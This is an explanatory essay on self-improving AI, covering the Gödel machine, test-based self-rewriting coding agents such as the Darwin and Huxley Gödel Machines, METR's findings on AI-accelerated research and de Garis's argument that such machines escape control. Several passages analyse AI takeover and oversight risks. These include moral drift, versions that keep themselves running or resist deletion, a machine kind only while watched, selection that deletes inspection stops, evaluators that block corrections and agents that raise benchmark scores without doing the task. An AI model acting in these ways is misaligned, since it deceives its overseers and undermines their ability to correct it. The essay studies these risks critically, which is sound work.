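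By then Steunebrink had Sleight, the programming system on which the Gödel machine was to run. It translates programs written in Scheme and runs them on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. A running program can read and change its own code, its variables and the record of which functions it is executing. It can easily break itself this way, but it can't crash the virtual machine.

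An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. A program needs access to its interpreter to change the rules by which it runs. That interpreter may have an interpreter of its own, and so on, forming what programmers call a reflective tower. Any real tower must end at a top interpreter that nothing can inspect. Sleight instead uses one interpreter and a stack of that interpreter's saved states to imitate a tower of any height. Steunebrink called this a "reflective bungalow".

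Steunebrink believed that the technical problem of letting a machine inspect itself at any time had been solved. He was still working on how to describe the system's rules of operation within a program that runs on it. The proof searcher needs this description to prove anything about its own behaviour. He told Muehlhauser that the rules were extremely simple but that theoretical hurdles such as Löb's theorem might remain, citing Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. He was collaborating with MIRI on the project.

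Steunebrink also didn't know how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that contained the prover itself. Provers are far stronger now, but none can find a proof that Löb's theorem rules out. The project had produced a platform for a Gödel machine, but he reported no case in which the system had proved a target theorem and rewritten itself.

Steunebrink was also developing another approach with partners in Reykjavik and elsewhere: AERA, a system meant to grow from a small starting program. He doubted that anyone could start an "ultimate algorithm" and just wait for it to transform the world. He thought people might instead have to raise their machines as they raise children, spending time with them, testing them occasionally and correcting them when necessary.

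## Coding agents that replace the proof with a test

Since 2025 several research groups have gone further than Steunebrink and built programs that rewrite themselves, by dropping the requirement for a proof. Each of these test-based self-improving agents changes its own code, tries the new version on a set of tasks, and uses the scores to decide which version to change next. One of them raised its score on a programming test by more than 40 percentage points.

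### The common loop

A coding agent consists of a large language model, which produces text, and an ordinary program called the scaffold. The scaffold turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command or changing a file, and passes the results back to the model. Because the scaffold is itself code, an agent that can fix a bug in another program can also edit its own scaffold.

The systems start from a single agent and repeat the same steps:

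1. Pick one version from an archive of earlier ones.
2. Have that version edit a copy of its own scaffold.
3. Run the copy on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that a computer can mark.
4. Store the copy and its score in the archive, so that later rounds can branch from it.

The earlier success-story algorithm also kept changes according to measured reward, but it had only one learner with one history. An archive keeps many versions side by side, so a bad change wastes only the effort of making and testing it.

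Language models made this practical. Earlier self-modifying systems had to search through low-level code or connection weights. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), with Schmidhuber as last author, argue in their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that language models greatly reduce the number of changes worth trying.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known of these systems came from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Canada and Sakana AI. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that for most changes to a coding agent, nobody can prove in practice that the change will help. A new tool for running tests, for example, may confuse an agent whose language model learned to work differently, even if the tool seems certain to be useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore measure the effect of each change.

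The starting agent was deliberately simple. It used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system produced one new agent per round for 80 rounds. In each round, OpenAI's o1 read the record of a task that the chosen parent had failed and the benchmark's hidden tests for that task, then described one general improvement as a request to a software engineer. The parent then carried out this request on its own code.

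A new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Its score doesn't affect admission, only its chance of becoming a parent later. That chance is proportional to a weight:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of working children it has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. With nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of an agent that solves 20 per cent of the tasks and has no children (0.047). The formula favours agents that solve more tasks, but shifts the search towards those with fewer working children.

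Schmidhuber's optimality theorem rules out a rewrite that blocks a better one later. The Darwin Gödel Machine has no such guarantee, but it can return to any version it has stored, which is a practical substitute. In one run, two ancestors of the best agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A system that accepted only immediate improvements would have abandoned that line of descent.

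An agent can edit its tools, its instructions to the language model, and the order in which it works, but it can't change the language model itself, the benchmark, the archive rule, the formula for choosing parents, or the step in which o1 picks the next improvement.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench asks an agent to fix reported problems in open-source Python projects, which can mean editing several files. Polyglot consists of smaller exercises in six programming languages. They also ran three reduced versions of the system to find out which parts mattered:

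| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system after 80 rounds | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always changes the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always branches from the best scorer so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

These figures come from subsets of the tasks. On the whole of Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

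The third row best shows how much recursion contributed. In that version the starting agent made all the changes, so the agents improved but the ability to modify them did not. It still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot. Recursive self-improvement in the strict sense therefore accounts for the remaining 11 and 10 points. This is a real gain, since three runs of the full system on Polyglot varied by only about 2 points, but most of the progress came from repeatedly asking a fixed agent for improvements and keeping an archive of the results.

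More direct evidence also suggests that the agents got better at changing themselves. In the full system, 51.3 per cent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent in a version where the starting agent made every change. The full system's run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, more than twice as much as either that version or the one without an archive.

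The changes were ones a human programmer might make. The system swapped a tool that overwrote whole files for one that could view selected lines and replace a particular piece of text. It also began making several attempts at each task and having a language model choose the best one.

Some of the gains carried over to other models. On SWE-bench, the improved scaffold raised the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent. On Polyglot, a scaffold that had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini raised the scores of two Claude models by little more than 1 point each. Zhang, Hu and colleagues take both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the Polyglot scaffold seems to have mainly suited the model it evolved with.

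### Judging a version by its descendants

Schmidhuber's closest link to the new agents is *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2025), first posted in October 2025 as a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, which he did not co-write. Its eight authors are all at KAUST. Wenyi Wang and Piotr Piękos share first authorship, and Schmidhuber is listed last, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher who supervised the work.

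The successor addresses a flaw in choosing parents by score. An agent may solve many tasks and still be poor at producing better agents. In the version published in 2026, Wang and colleagues tested how well different measures for choosing parents predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean none. The Darwin Gödel Machine's measure had a correlation of 0.29 on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot.

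The Huxley-Gödel Machine pools the results of an agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade:

clade score = tasks solved by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its two children solve 6 of 20 each. Its clade score, which pools the results of all three, is 24/60, or 40 per cent. Agent B solves only 8 of 20, but its children solve 12 and 13, so its clade score is 33/60, or 55 per cent. A search guided by individual scores would choose A as a parent, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine selects B because it uses clade scores. Its clade scores had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with the best descendant's score when agents with more test results were given more weight. Without the weighting, its lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on the SWE-bench tasks shrinks to 0.51 against 0.41.

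The Huxley-Gödel Machine also stops testing weak agents early. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a whole batch of tasks, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses after each task whether to test an existing agent again or make a new one. It makes a new one when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, which allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

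Wang and colleagues compared three systems, each with the same starting agent and 800 task attempts. The third was SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) says that SICA always has the best agent so far make the next change.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Computing time | Polyglot | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
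| SICA | 50.0% | Failed partway | 25.4% | 572 CPU-hours |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 CPU-hours | 27.1% | 2,385 CPU-hours |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 CPU-hours | 30.5% | 347 CPU-hours |

The saving in time is large. The lead in score is not, because on 60 tasks it comes to 34 solved instead of 32.

A longer run on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which people had checked were solvable, raised a stronger starting agent's score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues then tested the final agent on tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used. It solved 40.1 per cent of them, compared with 34.8 per cent for the starting agent and 39.6 per cent for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed scaffold running on the same language model. The lead over SWE-agent is one task out of 207, so the paper's phrase "human-level" is fair if it means a tie with a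 good human design.

The paper also includes a theorem that a program with access to the true value of each clade could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. A clade's true value is the expected score of the best agent that the search would eventually find in it. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score counts, that tests can be repeated under the same conditions, that proofs take no time, and that every self-modification uses exactly one unit of a fixed budget.

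These assumptions remove most of what made Schmidhuber's problem hard. His machine has a single lifetime, collects reward throughout it, and uses up some of it on every step of proof search. The actual Huxley-Gödel Machine also has only an estimate of each clade's value, based on the descendants produced so far. The theorem gives a good reason to look at descendants, but it doesn't make the system's rewrites optimal.

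### Opening up more of the loop

Three systems from 2026 each change a different step. HyperAgents lets agents edit the step that proposes improvements. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that the Darwin Gödel Machine gets better at improving itself only because its task and its self-modification are both programming. Getting better at writing poetry would not make an agent better at rewriting its own code. In HyperAgents, one editable program contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the whole program, including itself.

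On Polyglot, this system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although nobody had tailored it to programming. It also improved at reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for training robots, which the older system struggled with unless it was specially adapted. The meta agents also added a lasting memory and a way of tracking performance.

One experiment tested whether the system had learned how to improve. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took agents that had developed on paper reviewing and robotics tasks and had them produce graders for olympiad mathematics. They did this well, and nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, not the task agent. This is better evidence of recursive self-improvement than a rising score on one benchmark. However, the language models, the benchmarks and, in the main experiments, the method of choosing parents stayed fixed, and the researchers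 state that the results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, mostly at the University of Cambridge, describe a system whose evaluator can be replaced. They start from the problem that many tasks can't be marked automatically. No program can check whether a scientific paper is good, but records of which papers human reviewers accepted can be used to test an AI reviewer. The system therefore develops reviewers and writers together.

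The search runs in epochs. During each epoch, one frozen reviewer marks all the writers' work while rival reviewers compete on the human decisions. At the end of the epoch, a rival takes over only if it did better on those decisions. If one does, the system erases every score that depended on the old reviewer, so that marks given under different standards aren't averaged together. Within each epoch, the system searches much as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) explains that scoring by descendants gives credit to edits that don't raise a benchmark score immediately.

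Iacob and colleagues compared the new system with a version of HyperAgents that used the Huxley search and fixed evaluators. Both used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. The new system also developed a code reviewer. At low reasoning effort, the new system solved 82.1 per cent of unseen tasks and the fixed version solved 75.0 per cent. GPT-6 Astra in a plain scaffold solved 68.8 per cent at low effort and 83.0 per cent at high effort. On Polyglot, where the searches used a different model, the new system had a smaller lead over the fixed version, with 71.7 per cent against 69.9 per cent.

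In paper writing, the share of papers accepted by a panel of AI agents rose from 21.8 to 40.5 per cent, though human reviewers might be less impressed. AI reviewers also tended to be too lenient towards AI-written papers. To correct this, the system gave later reviewers credit for rejecting papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted, and it eventually produced a reviewer that was equally strict on human and machine writing.

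The same method can change the tasks instead of the evaluator. In one experiment, agents designed rewards for teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and were then tested on whether those rewards could also teach it to jump. Adding increasingly large obstacles to the walking task raised the average jumping score from 0.306 to 0.365. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without them. Iacob and colleagues report that this result matches that of HyperAgents at about a quarter of the cost, though they used a different language model.

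*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the evidence that an agent sees before it edits itself. In the earlier systems, an agent usually looks at one failure. Here it can also compare its own attempts at two tasks, or its failure on a task with another agent's attempt at the same task. The archive already contains these attempts, so the comparisons need no extra tests.

Their mathematical model shows why this helps. Suppose a task depends on five features of the scaffold, exactly one of which is faulty. An agent that has seen only this failure and picks a feature at random has a one in five chance of finding the fault. If it has also failed a second task that shares only two of those features, and both failures have the same cause, its chance rises to one in two. If the causes differ, comparing the failures would mislead the agent.

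On Polyglot, the scaffold evolved by this method raised the score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent. The same scaffold reached 96.9 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The Qwen gain is the largest of the group, but the systems used different language models and in some cases different subsets of tasks, so their Polyglot scores can't be ranked or used to show that comparison works better than the other ideas.

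### What remains of the Gödel machine

| System | Self-reference | Proof | Global optimality | Modifiable evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All software, including the searcher and axioms | Required for each rewrite until a rewrite removes the rule | Yes, relative to its axioms, utility function and first searcher | Yes, if the new utility function is provably better by the old one |
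| Darwin Gödel Machine | The scaffold | Dropped | Dropped | No |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The scaffold | Dropped | Only in a theorem that assumes the true clade values | No |
| HyperAgents | The scaffold and the step that proposes changes | Dropped | Dropped | No |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The scaffold, the step that proposes changes and the learned evaluators | Dropped | Only the Huxley theorem, within one epoch | Yes, if the new evaluator does better on fixed, labelled examples |
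| Mendel Gödel Machine | The scaffold | Dropped | Dropped | No |

Without the proof, Löb's theorem is no longer an obstacle. An agent doesn't have to show that its successor's reasoning is sound, because a successor that reasons badly will tend to score badly. But this works only where failure does little harm. All these agents develop in repeatable tests, usually in a sealed-off part of a computer, and the parent stays in the archive if the child breaks. Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine for the harder case of a robot with a single life, which can't try out a rewrite that might wreck it and then go back to the previous version.

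A fixed evaluator makes a system easier to correct than the original Gödel machine, which may reject a correction such as a penalty for blocked fire exits. The designer of a Darwin Gödel Machine can add fire exits to the benchmark and run the search again, because the agents cannot change the scoring. Designers lose some of this control in the Red Queen Gödel Machine, but people still choose the labelled examples that determine which evaluator is selected.

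### Sakana AI's laboratory

Sakana AI, which helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, now has a group working full time on such systems, the Recursive Self-Improvement Lab in Tokyo. In early June 2026, WinBuzzer's *Sakana AI Opens Lab For Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reported that the lab had opened. Its founding statement, Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, describes four phases. The company would first build models designed to work as agents, then use them to automate research. Later the agents would write and test the code of the models they run on. In the last phase, countries and institutions without huge computing resources could build their own systems in the same way.

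The plan depends on self-improvement needing little computing power. Japan has far less of it than the largest American and Chinese companies, and Sakana AI presents this as a useful constraint. Its best evidence is ShinkaEvolve, a program that it says solved complex optimisation problems after only 150 trials. The Darwin Gödel Machine is weaker evidence because a two-week run costing $22,000 improved only the scaffold around the language model, and training a new model usually costs far more. Such agents can also raise a score without doing the task better. In the founding statement, Sakana AI says it has already seen changes pass benchmarks but fail in deployment.

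Schmidhuber joined Sakana AI in September 2026, more than three months after the laboratory's launch, so he did not found it. The company describes his role there as directing research towards recursive self-improvement and "physical AI", meaning AI that acts in the physical world. He does not seem to lead the laboratory day to day, because Sakana AI tells applicants in a job advertisement that they will work directly with David Ha, the chief executive. In the announcement of his appointment, Schmidhuber talked about robots and about models that simulate the world, but did not mention agents that rewrite their own code.

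### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Schmidhuber holds that self-improvement in software has become practical, but that full self-improvement needs hardware too. The agents described so far support the first claim only in a narrow sense, because they rewrite the scaffold and leave the language model unchanged. Wang and colleagues say they treat the model's weights as fixed hardware. One has to look at the companies that train the models to see whether AI is helping to improve them.

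METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic. It examined internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have worked at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help.

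The estimate is very uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Lorica reports that the estimate moved between 1.1 and 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

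Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration: progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, concludes from that assessment that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The company had said only that it might do so imminently. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but one doubling doesn't establish that each gain will bring the next one sooner, which Good's intelligence explosion requires.

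Later in November, METR published an update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". That is a problem for any system that relies on tests, including the self-improving agents, because a benchmark that nearly every version passes is no longer useful for identifying the better ones.

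At Anthropic, people still direct the research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested whether AI could make a discovery on its own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the October experiment, in which AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' models had never seen the paper about it, and the agents could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best effort achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. According to the article's subtitle, AI will claim to have done better.

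The two results are compatible because AI can double the pace of a research team by writing code and running experiments while people still supply most of the new ideas. One human method is a small sample, and Epoch AI describes its results as early. But an agent that improved its own language model without human help would have to make discoveries of this kind repeatedly, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors have mostly found better tools and ways of working for a model trained by somebody else.

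The evidence on hardware is less direct. METR's finding that extra computing power did not explain the acceleration suggests that software can speed up research considerably before anyone redesigns a chip. But the acceleration might not continue on a fixed stock of computers, because AI that proposes more experiments also needs more machines to run them on. Sakana AI is betting that better methods can substitute for much of that extra hardware. If Schmidhuber is right, such methods can take self-improvement only part of the way, and a machine would have to get better computers built to go further.

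## Why de Garis thought self-modifying machines could not be controlled

De Garis also expected the pace of AI to depend on hardware. In the abstract of *What If AI Succeeds?*, he predicted that computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has neurons within one human generation, and that researchers would learn to use them as a brain does within two. In his May 1989 essay, he explained why he thought people would then lose control.

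### The argument in seven steps

De Garis doesn't number his steps, but the argument runs like this:

1. Electronic signals travel about a million times faster than signals between neurons. Genes fix the brain's design, while a machine can keep adding components.
2. The machine can run "Darwinian experiments" on itself, changing parts of its own structure and keeping the changes that succeed.
3. A smarter machine redesigns itself better and faster, so improvement speeds up until people can no longer follow it.
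4. Every design has "givens" at the top, structures that no higher structure judges. If the machine changes one of these, nothing is left to say whether the change was good.
5. Living things have the same problem, and their test is survival. The machine may have no other test either.
6. Moral attitudes are physical states, in a circuit as in a brain. Changes to the circuit can therefore remove any sympathy for people.
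7. So nobody can be sure that built-in rules will last. De Garis's example is the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which forbid a robot to harm people and oblige it to obey them.

De Garis accepted that people would build machines that were intelligent in some ways and totally obedient, but he didn't count them as artilects, which he took to be beyond human control "by definition". Part of his conclusion therefore follows from how he defined the word. That leaves open whether a machine that can modify itself would become an artilect in his sense.

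### How the steps hold up

The speed comparison is sound. A fast nerve fibre carries a signal at about 100 metres per second, so crossing 10 centimetres of brain takes a millisecond. Light covers the same distance 3 million times faster. De Garis adds that a machine has no obvious limit on its number of components. Signal delay does set a limit, because signals take longer to cross a larger machine, but a computer would have to be 300 kilometres wide before light needed a millisecond to cross it. This does not yet show that such a machine could not be controlled, because a fast machine can still follow its instructions.

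Machines now experiment on themselves, and one of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, comes close to what de Garis described 36 years earlier. But he imagined random changes, as in his own genetic algorithms, while the Darwin Gödel Machine gets its changes from a language model, and they are the sort a programmer might make.

When de Garis argues that the machine's morals may drift, he assumes that it can't foresee the effects of its changes, but when he argues that improvement will speed up, he assumes that it chooses its changes well. A machine that understood its own design well enough to redesign it quickly might also see which changes would alter its attitudes, and avoid them. He could plausibly reply that no mind fully understands a mind as complicated as itself, but that limit would also slow down the redesigning.

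Whether improvement speeds up depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. If the first redesign takes a year and each one halves the time needed for the next, the machine can complete any number of redesigns within two years. If each redesign doubles the machine's speed but the next one takes twice as much work, every redesign takes a year and there is no take-off. De Garis writes that the process "may grow exponentially" but gives no reason to expect the first case rather than the second. METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence of a speed-up, though they come from one company where people still direct the research.

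De Garis is right that a chain of judges has to end somewhere, and that nothing judges the last one. But the machine can still judge a change to that last judge beforehand, using the structure it has now. Someone offered a drug that would make them stop caring about their children can refuse it because they care about them today. Its current standard is enough if the machine can foresee what the change will do and the change doesn't happen by accident.

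De Garis calls it "just possible" that the machine has no alternative to using survival as a test. But survival is a test only if failures die, and a machine could live for ever. A failed experiment might not let its parent switch it off. The machines could then limit their experiments and stagnate, replace older versions with newer ones, or leave for space in search of resources for a growing population. The coding agents of 2025 and 2026 don't have this difficulty, because a failed version is a file in an archive and can't stop anyone from deleting it. The difficulty would arise if versions could act outside the test and keep themselves running.

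Because moral attitudes have a physical basis, a change to the machine could alter them, but it won't necessarily do so. The risk depends on how many changes the machine makes and how well it checks each one. Suppose each change has a one in 1,000 chance of damaging the circuits that make the machine care about people. The chance that those circuits survive 1,000 changes undamaged is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. If better checking cuts the risk per change to one in a million, the chance of surviving 1,000 changes rises to 99.9 per cent, but over a million changes it falls back to 37 per cent. So de Garis is right that a constant risk, however small, rules out a lasting guarantee. For the guarantee to last, the machine's checking would have to keep improving as fast as the changes accumulated.

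De Garis also thinks people couldn't check the changes themselves, because understanding them would take a greater intellect than theirs. But checking doesn't always require understanding. A chess player who can't follow a computer's moves can still see who won, and a simple program can check a proof that no person could have found. Both cases depend on a clear test, though, and nobody has one for sympathy. A machine that was kind only while people watched it would pass the obvious tests.

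De Garis concludes only that people "could never be sure" the machines would stay favourable to them. His argument supports this but not the stronger claim that control would fail, and it gives no way to estimate how likely failure is.

### Survival or the old utility function

De Garis asked how a machine could judge a change to its own top level. Fourteen years later, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine offered a way to do this without a higher judge, by evaluating the change with its current utility function. But a person still has to write the first utility function, and the machine has no standard by which it could judge that function wrong. The design therefore still depends on de Garis's givens, which are now set when the machine starts rather than fixed at its top level.

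The two tests can give opposite results for the same change. Suppose a program runs a warehouse and stops for inspection one hour in every ten. If its utility function gives enough weight to inspections, it will reject a rewrite that deletes the stops. Now suppose that both versions exist in equal numbers and that each copy makes another copy of itself after every 10 hours of running. After 1,000 hours, the version with inspections has doubled 90 times and the version without them 100 times. If nothing else limits their numbers, the version without inspections outnumbers the other by about 1,000 to 1, without any program having to aim for that result or judge it an improvement.

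Survival can select only among versions that differ, pass on their differences and compete for something. A single Gödel machine has no rivals, so this kind of selection doesn't apply to it. De Garis also has to assume that people don't choose the survivors. Dog breeders choose which dogs breed, and de Garis likewise wrote the score used for selection in his own genetic algorithms. The coding agents' prospects also depend on benchmarks that people chose.

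Schmidhuber's test needs a goal written as a formula, true axioms, and proofs that the machine can find in time. It also needs perfect hardware, because a faulty memory chip can flip a bit in the utility function without any proof that the change is useful. If copies of a Gödel machine spread, some with such errors, selection for survival would start to act on them too.

### How much computing an artilect might do

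In his 2008 conference paper, de Garis put numbers on the gap between brains and artilects by counting bit flips, changes of a single binary digit from 0 to 1 or back.

| Machine | Where the figure comes from | Flips per second | Multiple of a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ connections each × 10 bits a second | 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Handheld device | 10²⁴ atoms, one bit each, × 10¹⁵ flips a second | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁴ |
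| Asteroid-sized machine | The same technology on a larger scale | 10⁵² | 10³⁶ |

The brain figure follows from its inputs, but the handheld figure is ten times too high, since 10²⁴ × 10¹⁵ is 10³⁹. The inputs are also rough. De Garis put the number of neurons in the brain at a trillion in 1989 and at a tenth of that in 2008. Errors of this size hardly matter, because the gap he claimed is a factor of a trillion trillion.

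The asteroid needs 10³⁷ atoms to reach 10⁵² flips, and that many atoms of ordinary rock would make a lump about half a kilometre across. De Garis and Korkin (2001) gave 10⁵⁵ flips for an asteroid-sized machine in an earlier article, *An artificial brain*. That would take a rock ten times as wide, so both figures could be right for different asteroids.

Heat is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Erasing a bit at room temperature gives off at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated in 1961. A handheld device that erased 10³⁹ bits a second would give off about 3 × 10¹⁸ watts, more than 15 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. De Garis knew that such circuits would explode. He proposed reversible computing, which avoids this minimum by never erasing bits, and wrote that it generates no heat. But in known designs, a reversible circuit produces less heat only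 as it runs more slowly, and he wanted every atom to switch in a millionth of a billionth of a second.

De Garis extended Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, and expected storage to reach one bit per atom by about 2020. But a large hard drive in 2008 held about a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Reaching 10²⁴ bits by 2020 would take 37 more doublings, or one about every four months. At the rate he quotes, those doublings would not be complete until sometime between 2045 and 2082. Moore's law also describes flat chips. A square centimetre of surface with one bit on every atom would hold only about 10¹⁵ bits, and the rest would have to come from stacking layers into a solid block.

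Commercial products fell far short of de Garis's forecast. In 2020 the largest handheld drives stored about 100 terabytes, less than a billionth of his figure. Laboratory research came closer. In 2017 physicists at IBM stored a bit on a single holmium atom, using a special microscope and temperatures close to absolute zero.

Even 10³⁹ flips a second would not amount to intelligence. A device that switched every bit on and off for ever would reach that speed and compute nothing useful. The speed would also not help much with a blind search for programs, such as the Gödel machine's. With ten instructions to choose from, a computer 10²⁴ times as fast could search programs only 24 instructions longer in the same time. De Garis concedes in the same paper that speed is not enough. He writes that the best supercomputers of 2008 were already close to his figure for the brain but were "far from being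 intelligent by human standards".

De Garis thought neuroscience would supply what was missing. An undated profile on the website of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, *Hugo de Garis*, quotes him as calling real AI "still many decades away", because people would first have to scan the brain and analyse the results. The language models behind today's coding agents did not need this step, since they learned mostly from text. His timetable has held up better. In 1989 he expected the decision about artilects to come in 20 to 50 years, or between 2009 and 2039.

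### How CAM-Brain grew its circuits

In the CAM-Brain project, which he started at ATR in 1993, de Garis tried to evolve the parts of an artificial brain without waiting for neuroscientists to work out how a real one works. CAM stands for "cellular automata machine". A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update together at each tick of a clock, each according to its own state and its neighbours' states. De Garis and Korkin compare it to a chessboard whose squares change colour by fixed rules.

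With enough rules, lines of cells can grow across the grid like nerve fibres and carry signals. De Garis's first version needed 11,000 rules on a flat grid and more than 60,000 in three dimensions, far too many to build into a chip. Felix Gers simplified the model until it was small enough to fit on one. His version used single-bit signals and a cube of 13,824 cells (24 × 24 × 24).

A string of about 91,000 binary digits, the circuit's "chromosome", determined where the neurons were and how their fibres grew. Each neuron sent out axons, which carry signals away from it, and dendrites, which bring signals in. Where an axon ran into a dendrite, they connected. Each incoming signal raised or lowered the neuron's counter by 1. When the count passed a threshold, usually 2, the neuron fired and the counter reset to zero.

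A genetic algorithm then grew a circuit from each chromosome, fed in test signals, compared the output with a target and bred from the best. A large run grew 60,000 circuits and tested each for up to 1,000 ticks, which comes to 829 billion cell updates. This took 69 minutes on an earlier special-purpose computer from MIT. At that rate, a brain of 10,000 circuits would have taken about 500 days.

The CAM-Brain Machine was much faster because it did the work in hardware. Korkin's company Genobyte, in Boulder, Colorado, built it from 72 chips that users can rewire by loading a string of bits. Each chip held 192 cells, so together they held the whole cube and could update all of it at every tick. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000), in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, give a top speed of 152 billion cell updates a second and say that evolving a circuit takes about a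 second, but by their own figures the largest runs would take five and a half seconds.

The machine stored each finished circuit, or module, in memory. To run a whole brain, it loaded the modules into the same 72 chips one after another, ran each briefly and saved its output for the others to use.

De Garis and colleagues tested sample modules in software before the machine arrived. One had to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. After about 20 generations it scored 240 out of 256, losing some of the other points because signals took time to cross the cube. Another evolved to fire more when a line moved across its field of view than when random dots appeared, as some cells in a cat's brain do. Over 90 ticks it output 35 more 1s for the line than for the dots. The team had "no idea" how this circuit worked, and said evolution offered "superior engineering, but inferior science".

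These circuits support de Garis's claim that evolved machines can be too complicated to understand, but they are not evidence that such machines escape control. People chose each module's task, decided how to score it, and decided how to connect the modules. No module could rewrite its own chromosome or the method that bred it.

That dependence on people also became the bottleneck. De Garis and colleagues allowed half an hour for an engineer to think up each module's function, test signals and connections. For 32,000 modules, that is 16,000 hours, or two years' work for four people, while the machine could evolve all of them in about two days. According to the profile of de Garis, this is the system's main limitation, because many kinds of learning don't have one correct output for each input.

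### A billion neurons by 2001

In December 1997 de Garis still expected to reach his goal of a billion neurons by 2001. He already had 10 million, according to a statement from his website reproduced in a mailing-list post, *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*. A year later he and his colleagues said the new machine could have at most 32,768 modules of up to 1,152 neurons each, or 37.7 million neurons, and added that a billion was still reachable "if we really want". By 2001 the plan was for 64,000 modules and 75 million neurons.

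All these later figures describe the machine's capacity rather than a working brain. *Genobyte's brain thinks for itself* reports that Guinness recognised the machine in its 2001 records as the world's most complex artificial brain, with 74.5 million neurons. The robot cat that Korkin showed the reporter was a simulation on his laptop.

Broderick (2002), in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, reposted de Garis's account of how the project ended. De Garis's Brussels employer, Starlab, bought a machine for half a million dollars. Turning it on often cut off the building's power, and it worked properly only after a move to a building with better wiring and air conditioning. By de Garis's account, Starlab then failed to pay in full, and his hardware partner switched the machine off over the internet. Starlab went bankrupt in June 2001.

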